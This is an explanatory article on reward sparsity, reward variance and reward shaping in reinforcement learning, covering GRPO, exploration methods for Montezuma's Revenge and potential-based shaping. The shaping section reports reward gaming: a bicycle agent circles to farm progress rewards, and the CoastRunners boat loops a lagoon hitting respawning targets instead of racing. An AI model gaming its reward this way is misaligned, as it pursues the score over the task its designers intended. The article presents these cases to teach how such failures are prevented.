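# Sparse and dense rewards and reward variance in reinforcement learning: effects on how reliably agents learn

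## What is meant by sparse, dense and variable reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something, receives a number, called a reward, that rates how well it did, and adjusts itself to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and language models this way. Whether the training works depends a good deal on the rewards. Rewards are sparse if, for example, a robot gets only zeros until it reaches its goal, and dense if it gets a slightly different number after every movement. Rewards are variable if tries at the same task can get very different scores, whether because some tries were better or because the grading was inconsistent.

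### Policy, attempt, reward

The *policy* is the rule the program uses to pick its actions. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A robot's policy turns camera images into motor commands. A language model's policy turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). An *attempt*, also called an episode, rollout or trajectory, is one complete run at a task. The *reward* is the number the program receives, either after each step or only at the end, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward. Many systems discount that sum, so that rewards further in the future count for less. Language-model training generally doesn't, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because the goal is to improve the whole answer.

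The algorithms that popularised reinforcement learning for language models are policy-gradient methods. They let the current policy make some attempts, score them, and then change the weights θ by a small amount:

Δθ ∝ A(y) · ∇ log π(y)

Here y is an attempt, and π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to it. ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely, and A(y) measures how good y was. Attempts like y become more likely if A(y) is positive and less likely if it is negative. Because the reward enters only as a multiplier, it doesn't have to be differentiable. It can be a pass/fail mark from a test program or a person's opinion.

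Using the plain reward as A(y) would work in principle, but inefficiently. If every attempt earns between 90 and 100 points, each sampled attempt gets a large push upwards, the poor ones nearly as large as the good ones, and it takes a great many samples to tell them apart. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, typically the average reward that the policy currently earns. The difference is called the *advantage*. With an average of 95, an attempt worth 97 has an advantage of +2 and an attempt worth 91 has an advantage of −4. Subtracting a baseline does not bias the update as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the action taken. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so a constant push on all of them cancels out on average.

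Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) train another network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same question (64 of them in DeepSeek's training), scores each, and computes

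advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in an attempt then gets that attempt's advantage. If two answers in a group of eight are right and earn 1 while six are wrong and earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the eight is right, it gets +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts earn the same reward. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division to avoid this bias, but this weakens the push on hard questions that the policy has solved only once or twice.

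### Dense over steps and dense over attempts

A *sparse reward* is zero, or constant, except at rare events. *MDP Playground* (2019), a set of test environments for learning algorithms, gives the example of a tennis player who wins a point by serving an ace. A *dense reward* changes with most of what the agent does, as when a robot arm loses points in proportion to its squared distance from a target.

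A sparse reward can have the same nonzero value at every step before the goal. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that has to bring a crystal into a target orientation. In the sparse version, the agent lost one point for each step, whichever way it moved, and earned 100 for reaching the target. The dense version based the reward on the direction and size of each move. Over five training runs of each version, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but ended at the same level.

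Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, note that few papers that blame sparse reward for their difficulties define it. They define reward density as the fraction of a task's possible transitions, or moves from one situation to the next, that give more than the base reward. A task is sparse if its density is far below one. In one small maze, three of the 101 transitions led to the goal, so the density was about 0.03. When they blocked up to four unrewarded transitions, the density rose because fewer of them remained, but an agent moving at random reached the goal less often. Reward density is therefore a poor guide to how hard rewards are to find. Similarly, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports that on three tasks with equally infrequent rewards, the same exploration bonus had three different effects on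 how the tested networks compared.

These counts are all taken over steps, but for a language model, how rewards differ between attempts often matters more. For example, a reward model, a network trained to grade answers, might score a finished essay 0.73. This reward is as sparse as possible over steps, since it is a single number given after hundreds of tokens. It is still dense over attempts, because eight essays on the same subject will get eight different scores, and any two can be compared.

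With a verifier, a program that marks answers as right or wrong, the density over attempts depends on the policy. If the policy solves a problem half the time, two attempts will get different marks half the time. If it solves the problem once in a thousand tries, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts will contain a right answer. In the other groups every attempt gets zero, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) measures this kind of density as the share of tasks on which rewards differ within a group. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) instead measures the share of pairs of attempts within a group that earn the same reward, where a lower share means a denser reward.

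The density of rewards over steps can change without affecting how attempts compare with each other. In *Policy-Based Bayesian Experimental Design for Non-Differentiable Implicit Models* (2022), an agent designs a series of scientific experiments. In the sparse version, the agent receives its whole reward after the last experiment. In the dense version, it is rewarded after each experiment by the amount its score increased. These increases add up to the final score, so an attempt's total reward is the same in both versions, but the dense version performed significantly better. A likely reason is that each reward arrives right after the step that produced it, and Molinghen and Lenaerts found direct evidence that this timing matters. They rewarded agents for completing a subtask, either immediately or up to four steps later. The density was the same in every version, and agents learned better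 the sooner the reward came.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that even a single reward at the end gives every token a learning signal, because training passes that reward back along the sequence. But under plain GRPO the signal is the same for every token, so a brilliant line and a mistake in the same correct proof get equal credit.

### Reward variance, and how much of it is noise

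*Reward variance* is the spread of the rewards that one policy earns on one task. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it as the average squared distance from the mean, or equivalently, half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent attempts. It depends on how far apart the rewards are, not on how they are ranked. A reward model could rank a thousand answers perfectly and still produce almost no variance if it scored them all between 0.50 and 0.51. Razin and colleagues prove that learning is slow when the variance is this low. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so comparing two reward models is fair only when their scores are on the same scale.

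The definition is limited to one task because scores across a whole training set also vary with the difficulty of the questions. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, a grader awarded points to answers to medical and science questions from a list of criteria. Only between 9 and 20 percent of the total variance in scores lay within single questions, depending on the subject and on the size of the group of answers sampled for each question. The rest lay between questions, and GRPO removes it by subtracting each group's mean score, so the policy can't learn from it.

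Even within one task, part of the variance may be worthless. *Reward noise* is the part that arises when the same behaviour gets different scores. A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, separates it from the rest:

Var(R) = Var(E[R|y]) + E[Var(R|y)]

R is the reward and y is an attempt. E[R|y] is the average score that attempt y would get if the same grader scored it many times, so Var(E[R|y]), the signal, measures how much attempts differ in their average score. Var(R|y) measures how much a single attempt's score varies between gradings, and its average over all attempts, E[Var(R|y)], is the noise.

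Suppose a policy gives answer A half the time and answer B the other half. If A always scores 1 and B always scores 0, the mean reward is 0.5, every reward is 0.5 away from it, and the variance is 0.25. Grading either answer again would give the same score, so all of the variance is signal. If a coin flip decides each score instead, half the rewards are still 1 and half are still 0, so the variance is still 0.25. But A and B now both average 0.5, so all of the variance is noise. Someone who saw only the list of rewards could not tell the two cases apart.

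An intermediate case is a grader who gets one mark in ten wrong. Answer A now averages 0.9 and answer B averages 0.1. The signal is 0.16 and the noise is 0.09, so the total is again 0.25. The gap between the answers has shrunk from 1 to 0.8, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives the same factor for the learning signal that remains when marks are sometimes flipped.

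GRPO also treats coin-flip rewards the same as rewards from a perfect grader. A group with four heads and four tails gets advantages of +1 and −1, exactly as it would if a perfect grader had marked four attempts correct and four wrong, and the weights move in a direction determined by the coin flips. Over many updates these moves tend to cancel, but they still use up the policy's attempts.

In practice, some of this noise comes from graders. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) describes how a language model acting as judge can score the same answer differently when only the presentation changes, and treats each observed score as the true reward plus a random error. *Learning to Present* (2026), which studies an agent that makes slides, splits its rewards the same way and compares the spread of the true rewards with the size of the error. According to its analysis, learning should become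 unreliable when the error is larger than the spread.

Luck in the environment does similar damage. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, trained language-model agents on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice where a move may carry the player somewhere unintended. For each update they kept mainly the tasks with the highest reward variance, on the theory that these teach the most. That helped clearly as long as the randomness of the ice was between 0 and 50 percent. At 80 to 100 percent the benefit was gone, because by then a high variance mostly meant that some agents had slipped and others hadn't. (For the identity to count this luck as noise, y has to stand for what the policy chose to do and leave out what the ice did to it.)

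### Gradient variance is something else

*Gradient variance* is how much the estimated update differs from one sample of attempts to the next. Razin and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing it with reward variance, which is easy to do because reinforcement learning papers often use "variance" alone to mean gradient variance.

Reward variance and gradient variance are different quantities. If every attempt earns 100 points regardless of what it does, the reward variance is zero. Without a baseline, however, the update reinforces each sampled attempt with a weight of 100, so it varies widely from sample to sample. Subtracting the mean reward removes this variation without changing the rewards themselves. Conversely, if each update samples ten thousand attempts in the example with perfectly graded answers A and B, the reward variance stays at 0.25 but the gradient variance becomes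 tiny.

Reward variance and gradient variance are connected. *SATORI-R1* (2025), on models that reason about images, applies the law of total variance to the gradient and finds that part of its variance comes from differences in total reward between attempts. It concludes that lowering reward variance steadies training. This is mostly compatible with the view of Razin and colleagues, who want reward variance to be high enough, because reward variance can come from noise or from signal. Removing noise steadies the update with no drawback, while removing signal steadies it by making it smaller.

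### Three things that "robust" can mean

Calling a training method robust can mean that it succeeds on every run, that its performance doesn't collapse during training, or that the resulting policy still works when conditions change. A method can have one of these properties without the others, so each must be measured separately.

To measure how consistently training succeeds, researchers repeat it with different *random seeds*, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run, and measure the spread of the results. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) recommend using the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, along with the average result of the worst runs. They advise against the standard deviation because results often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the best achievable. They also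 found that the algorithms with the best median score were not always the most reliable.

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can give very different results. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a language model with two different rewards, using three seeds for each. On its main measure of behaviour, the runs rewarded for accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and those rewarded for faithful reasoning scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The two averages differ by about 0.06, while the accuracy runs differ among themselves by as much as 0.18. With only one run per reward, either reward could have scored higher.

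Collapse shows up in the training curve of a single run. Chan and colleagues measure the worst drops from one evaluation to the next, and the drawdown, which is how far performance has fallen below its highest point so far. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on language models that recommend items, reports a bad case. After about 850 steps, one model's KL divergence from its starting point (a measure that compares the probabilities two models give to the same text) had risen from 0.6 to 47. The reward was the share of people who had named a recommended item. When the rewards in a group of attempts differed by a single person's vote, their standard deviation was tiny, and GRPO, which divides by it, scaled that one vote up to the size of a unanimous verdict. The same reward trained a different model without trouble when a control on length was added, so this was the worst case,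 not a typical one.

A test of how an agent behaves under changed conditions has to differ from its training. Running a finished policy many times in the same environment, which Chan and colleagues also recommend, measures only its consistency. *DeepSeekMath* tested a mild change. Its reinforcement learning used only questions related to GSM8K and MATH, two English collections of mathematics problems, and the model also improved on all the other mathematics benchmarks in the report, including Chinese ones. A much harsher change is to stop the reward altogether, which is how psychologists test animals that they have rewarded only some of the time.

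## Robots and games rewarded only at the goal

If the only reward is at the goal, an agent has nothing to learn from until it gets there, and at first it can get there only by luck. Suppose a task is a series of N choices, each with one right and one wrong option. A wrong choice ends the attempt with no reward, and N right choices earn a reward of 1. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2^N, so it needs 2^N attempts on average to earn its first reward. That is about a thousand attempts for ten choices and about a million for twenty.

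If every right choice earned a reward, the agent would need about two tries to find the first one, two more to find the second, and so on. Twenty choices would take about 40 attempts. (This assumes that one reward is enough to learn a choice. Real agents need many more, but the gap between 40 and a million leaves plenty of room for that.)

Sparse reward also makes training less reliable, because the number of attempts needed to find the first reward has a standard deviation about as large as its mean. With twenty choices, about one training run in eleven would find the reward within 100,000 attempts, while one in seventeen would still not have found it after three million.

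The chain shows how quickly rewards become rare as the number of choices grows. Random attempts last only two choices on average, so an agent acting at random earns a reward about once every 2,000 steps on a ten-choice chain and about once every two million on a twenty-choice chain. Few real tasks are this strict, since there is usually more than one way to reach the goal.

### Turning failures into successes

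An agent that has not yet reached the goal can still learn from its failures. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player has learned something about how to hit that spot.

They demonstrated the method on a row of bits. Each move flips one bit, and the agent gets −1 per move until the row matches a target. Say the row starts at 0000, the target is 1111, and the agent flips bits 1, 3, 1 and 2. It ends at 0110, having earned −1 every time, which gives it no clue about which flips were good. Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) then does the following:

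1. It stores the four moves in a memory, called a replay buffer, with the target 1111 and the rewards the agent received.
2. It stores the same four moves a second time, but with 0110, the row the agent actually reached, as the target.
3. It recalculates the rewards for the new target. The last move now gets 0 instead of −1, because it completed 0110.
4. It trains the network on random samples from the memory, which contain both versions.

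Swapping the target is valid because the target influenced which bits the agent flipped but not what flipping them did. The swap requires an off-policy learning algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy, because an agent aiming for 0110 would have chosen differently. The network also takes the target as an input, so what it learns about reaching 0110 can help it reach 1111. Early in training, the substituted targets are ones that an untrained agent reaches by chance. They get harder as the agent improves, so nobody has to plan the sequence.

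Andrychowicz and colleagues used a Deep Q-Network (DQN), which estimates how much future reward each action will bring and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It solved rows of up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 bits with it. A 50-bit row has about a million billion possible states, far too many to visit, so encouraging the agent to visit new states wouldn't have solved the 50-bit task.

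They then trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box across a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The arm got −1 at each step unless the object was within a set distance of its target. DDPG, a similar algorithm for continuous movements, solved none of the three tasks on its own. Adding a bonus for rarely visited states helped a little, but only with the puck. With HER, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly, averaged over five random seeds. For the puck, HER had to use several states from later in the same attempt as substitute goals, instead of only the last one. The lifting task was made easier by starting half the training attempts with the box already in the gripper. With hand-written rewards based on the distance to the target, DDPG failed on all three tasks, with or without HER.

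On a physical robot, the lifting policy at first succeeded in only two of five trials. It had trained with the box's exact position, but the real robot had to estimate that position from a camera. After retraining with random errors of about a centimetre in its observations, the policy succeeded in five of five trials. The reward was the same both times, so the results suggest that varying what the agent saw in training made it more robust to changed conditions, though ten trials is a small sample.

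Hindsight experience replay (HER) works when the outcome of a failed attempt is itself a sensible goal. In many video games, a failed attempt ends with the player falling into a pit, and learning to reach that outcome is of little use.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a pyramid full of traps, with 24 rooms on the first level. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), to earn the first reward the player has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over an enemy, and climb a third ladder to a key. DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames. It explored by occasionally replacing the action it rated highest with a random one, which mostly makes the player jitter around one spot.

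The early agents probably failed partly because they had trouble learning from a few rewarded steps among millions of unrewarded ones, not only because they rarely reached a reward by chance. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, note that an agent moving at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps, roughly as often as it would complete a chain of 17 choices, and leaves the first room once every few million. An agent that plays for 200 million frames should therefore find the key many times. By 2018, better algorithms could reliably score about 2,500 without any special exploration method. After the first room, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

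*Novelty bonuses* fill the gaps with a second reward, for reaching something unfamiliar. This reward is dense over steps, though it shrinks as the agent gets to know the game. The simplest version counts how often the agent has seen each screen and pays less as the count rises. But game screens rarely repeat exactly, so almost every count would be zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, instead used a model that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. If ρ is its estimate for a screen, and ρ′ its estimate after seeing that screen one more time, the *pseudo-count* is

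N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more sighting of a screen doubles its estimated probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the pseudo-count is about 1, so the screen is nearly new. If the estimate only rises from 0.01 to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99. The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count, so it was ten times larger for the nearly new screen than for the other. The agent learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600.

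Burda and colleagues replaced the counting with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent has visited. Its predictions are worse for new screens than for familiar ones, so its error can serve as the bonus. After about two billion frames, agents with this bonus, called Random Network Distillation (RND), averaged 8,152 points. The same kind of agent without it averaged 2,497, and an average human player gets 4,753. Agents that received only the bonus, not the game's points, still found more than half the rooms.

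It's hard to say how much of the progress came from better bonuses. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses on the same modern agent, and the old pseudo-count bonus did as well as the newer ones, reaching 5,000 points within 200 million frames. The comparison was a little unfair to RND because it left out other techniques that had contributed to RND's original score.

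Some bonuses reward the agent for encountering randomness. Burda and colleagues also tested a bonus that rewarded the agent for failing to predict what would happen next, and the agent averaged only 400 points. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random, so an agent standing near a doorway can't know whether its next step will take it through. The agent walked back and forth between two rooms, collecting bonuses for outcomes it could never learn to predict. RND avoids this problem because its target numbers depend only on the screen. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), named after a thought experiment about an agent that keeps watching a television showing static, bases its bonus on learning progress instead. Its agent got a non-trivial score in *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

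Results also varied a lot between runs. When Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting with ten seeds instead of five, they got very different scores. They suspected that a few early choices, such as whether to leave the first room by the left or the right, strongly affected the score. However, they had also changed some of their code between the two experiments.

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argued that agents given bonuses for exploring lose track of promising places, and that their random moves throw them off course on the way back. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the places it has reached, grouping screens that look alike when shrunk to a coarse image. It picks a place from the archive, loads the game state saved there, makes random moves, and adds any new places to the archive. In the chain of twenty choices, an agent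 that can always restart from its furthest point needs two tries per choice, or 40 tries instead of a million.

This search produces a recorded sequence of moves, which would fail as soon as the game did anything different. A second phase turns the recording into a policy. The agent starts near the end of the recording, practises until it can finish from there, and then starts from earlier and earlier points. During this practice, the game randomly repeats some of the agent's actions.

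Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against a previous best of 11,618. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined places by room, position, level and keys held, it averaged 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. Go-Explore's final policies succeeded in 99 percent of trials, while PPO found no reward in a billion frames. An agent given a novelty bonus based on Go-Explore's definition of places also found none, even with 50 times as many frames as Go-Explore used to explore.

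Newer methods outperform these but reuse some of their parts. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, run many copies of a game at once with random moves. When the player dies in one copy, that copy restarts from the surviving copy with the most points, or from the most novel one if there is a tie. They measure novelty with RND and train the final policy backwards from the end, as Go-Explore does. They report that this method explores with about a tenth of the experience that novelty bonuses need. They also report the best scores so far on *Montezuma's Revenge* without game-specific knowledge, and success on simulated robot-hand tasks with sparse rewards.

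That method needs a simulator that can save and reload states, which a physical robot doesn't have. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes Wayfarer, an agent that doesn't need one. Wayfarer works out which regions of a game are poorly connected and learns skills for travelling between them, such as crossing a room. It can then choose a whole skill as if it were a single action. This lowers N in the chain, because a route of a hundred moves might take only a handful of decisions. The paper reports that Wayfarer achieved the best results on ten especially hard Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of play, with some of the largest gains in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

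### Starting over at random

A much simpler change is to return the agent to the start occasionally. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, tested this on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to leave a valley. They extended the valley to the left, creating a deep trap. The car earned +1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Before each training step, they returned the car to the start with a fixed probability, and the agent kept everything it had learned. They trained 2,048 DQN agents for 150,000 steps at each reset probability.

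At intermediate reset rates, more agents learned to reach the goal within 200 steps, and they learned to do so sooner. The resets ended long, useless trips into the trap early, so the agents reached the goal more often during training. When resets were too frequent, the car couldn't build up speed and the agents learned less well. Zhou and colleagues had first tuned the other settings to work as well as possible without resets, so a weak baseline doesn't explain the gain.

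Resets made no difference in the ordinary valley, where agents found the goal without help. They also didn't help in the extended valley when the reward was −1 per step instead of +1 at the goal. Both rewards are sparse, and a constant penalty doesn't indicate where the goal is, but the penalty probably led to more exploration because the network begins by rating all actions near zero. Each penalty then lowers the rating of an action the agent has tried, so untried actions start to look better.

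Resets can also speed up learning once the agent has found the goal. On a grid with the goal 40 steps away, resets helped a learning agent more than they helped a random walker find the goal. Zhou and colleagues explain that attempts that reach the goal despite the resets tend to be short and direct, so knowledge of the reward spreads back to the start in fewer successful attempts.

### When a sparse reward gives the better policy

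In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) accept that sparse rewards slow learning but argue that they can lead to a better final policy. They trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target with three different rewards, using 30 runs for each. The dense reward penalised distance from the target at every step and added +1 for being inside it. The second reward gave only the +1. The third, the minimum-time reward, gave −1 per step until the arm came almost to a stop at the target.

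The arm learned fastest with the dense reward. It learned slowest, and its progress varied most, with the minimum-time reward. But the final minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast in an easy version of the task and twice as fast in a hard one. In the hard version, they also earned more of the dense reward than the policies trained on it. This makes some sense, because under a constant penalty the arm can improve only by arriving sooner. However, the setups differed in more than how sparse the reward was. Only the minimum-time arm had to stop at the target, and its attempts ended when it stopped there, while attempts with the other rewards always ran for 1,000 steps.

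All this depends on the untrained policy reaching the goal often enough. Vasan and colleagues judged from their simulations that reaching it 10 times in 20,000 random steps would be enough, which is about the rate for a chain of ten choices. At that rate, roughly one training batch in eight contains a step that reached the goal. They then trained four physical robots from camera images, using a reward of −1 per step and five runs per robot.

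| Robot and task | Goal hits in 20,000 random steps | Training steps | Hours of robot experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm: bring its camera close to a bean bag | about 13 | 60,000 | 1.1 |
| UR5 arm: reach a red blob on a screen | 14.4 | 100,000 | 1.1 |
| Create mobile robot: drive to a green note | 18.8 | 100,000 | 1.25 |
| Vector mobile robot: drive to its charger | 11 | 160,000 | 4.4 |

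All four robots learned their tasks. Vasan and colleagues report that this took two to three hours, but Vector took longer, even excluding resets and battery charging. Their estimate may be too high for the Franka, since 60,000 steps at 25 per second take only 40 minutes. On the two arms, the final minimum-time policies were again faster than policies trained on a dense reward, but only slightly.

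The time limit on each attempt affected how often the robots hit the goal by chance. The untrained Franka arm got about 13 hits with limits of 3 or 6 seconds, but 7.8 with a limit of 30 seconds. A time limit is a reset at fixed intervals, so this result fits what Zhou and colleagues found.

The robot experiments don't seem to have been directly replicated, but later studies bear on parts of the argument. Results from a very different setting support the condition on the starting policy. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained video-generating models to solve puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. On mazes, 1,000 training steps raised the model's success rate from 66.1 to 72.9 percent. On a harder puzzle called FlowFree, the rate began at 2.4 percent and ended at 2.5. Since 2.4 percent is not an extremely low starting rate, the specific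 threshold of ten hits probably doesn't apply to other algorithms and tasks.

Evidence that sparse rewards lead to better final policies is more mixed. The crystal-aligning agent in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* did not reach a better final policy with its sparse reward. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) reports that starting with a sparse reward and switching to a dense one worked better than using a dense reward throughout, including on a reaching task with a UR5 arm. This supports using sparse reward early in training, which is when the chain example suggests it would do the most harm.

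Some newer robot training starts with a policy that has learned from successful demonstrations instead of with random behaviour. Such a policy already reaches the goal some of the time, so it doesn't have to find its first reward by luck. *DenseReward* (2026) starts with one such policy, π0, and improves it with PPO using a pass/fail reward at the end of each attempt. Adding a learned estimate of progress after every five actions gave equal or better results.

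## Hand-written rewards for progress towards a goal

In *reward shaping*, a designer rewards an agent for getting closer to the goal instead of waiting for it to find the goal by luck. In the chain of twenty choices, a reward for each right choice cut the expected number of attempts from a million to about 40. But the agent may learn to collect the rewards for progress without ever finishing the task.

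### The bicycle and the boat

In the late 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained agents to ride a simulated bicycle. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes agents that learned to balance without shaping. Their only reward was a penalty for falling over. At each step, an agent sensed the lean of the bicycle and the angle of the handlebars, then chose how hard to turn them and whether to shift its weight. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. On average, the 40 agents fell about 500 times before they could balance for 1,000 seconds. Although the penalty was sparse, the agents fell so often at first that they could learn from it straight away.

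Riding to a distant goal is harder, because an untrained agent almost never reaches it. Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for progress to this second task in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Their explanation, which Klassen quotes in the shaping lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), was that they had rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but had not punished it for riding away.

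A simple example shows why circling could earn more reward than riding to the goal. Suppose the agent gets one point for each metre it moves towards a goal a kilometre away and loses nothing for moving back. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 50 metres takes the agent 100 metres towards the goal and then back again, so it earns 100 points. Ten laps earn as much as riding to the goal, and the agent can earn more by continuing to circle.

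OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

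The game's designers, not OpenAI, wrote this reward, presumably for people who already wanted to win the race. DeepMind (2020) nevertheless treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. Such failures are hard to train away because they don't come from poor learning. Both agents had learned well, and circling was the best policy under the rewards they received, so more experience would only have made them better at it.

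### Charging for lost progress

The bicycle's reward paid for progress without charging for its loss. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to correct this in general. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. The agent then receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

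for each move from a state s to a state s′. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. It is 1 if the designer doesn't discount and slightly below 1 otherwise.

An example adapted from Klassen's lecture shows the difference. Four states, A, B, C and D, form a loop. A is three moves from the goal, B and D are two, and C is one. The agent loses 1 point for each move around the loop and gains 100 for the move from C to the goal, which ends the attempt. One designer adds 3 points for each move that brings the agent closer to the goal. Another sets the potential to −3 times the number of moves remaining, which gives −9 at A, −6 at B and D, −3 at C and 0 at the goal. Neither designer discounts future rewards.

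| Move | No shaping | 3 points for moving closer | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| B to C | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| C to D | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| D to A | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One full lap | −4 | +2 | −4 |
| A to B to C to goal | +98 | +107 | +107 |

With the one-sided bonus, each lap earns 2 points, so 54 laps earn more than going straight to the goal. An agent that circles for a while and then finishes earns even more. With the potential, each lap loses 4 points, as it did without shaping, while the direct route still earns a small reward at every step.

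The same cancellation happens on any path. If an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) produced by the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. If the potential is 0 wherever attempts end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. If an attempt never ends, discounting shrinks the other uncancelled term towards zero, so the result is the same. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and near-best policies stay near-best.

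An agent gains no advantage by standing still under this formula, even though it receives a small positive reward for each step it does so. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays at A receives 0.99 × (−9) + 9 = 0.09 points per step. If it stays there forever, the discounted total is 9 points, and an agent that goes to the goal also receives exactly 9 points from shaping.

A time limit can break the guarantee. If the designer stops the agent after a fixed number of steps and treats that as the end of the task, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the agent stops, so the agent gets more reward for stopping near the goal than far from it.

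Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any other addition can make a worse policy look best in some task. A designer who knows more about a particular task can sometimes use other additions safely. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies.

Potentials can also represent subgoals. In another of the tests that Klassen describes, an agent on a grid has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach an exit. The potential is

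Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is the estimated number of steps for going straight to the exit from the start. If t is 20, each flag raises the potential by 4. The agent can't earn that rise twice, because the count doesn't go up again when it revisits a flag's square. A boat-race reward built on the share of the course completed would have had the same property, and circling in a lagoon would have earned nothing. The agent that designs scientific experiments, described earlier, in effect used its score so far as a potential.

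### When shaping saves experience

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that an agent will find it quickly. Giving every state the same potential would satisfy the theorem but provide no guidance. A potential that rises towards a dead end would also leave the best policy unchanged, but the agent might spend a long time in the dead end before finding that policy.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* studies agents that store reward estimates for each action. It shows that an agent that gets shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with its estimates set to the potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess at how much reward each action will bring, and how much it helps depends on how good that guess is.

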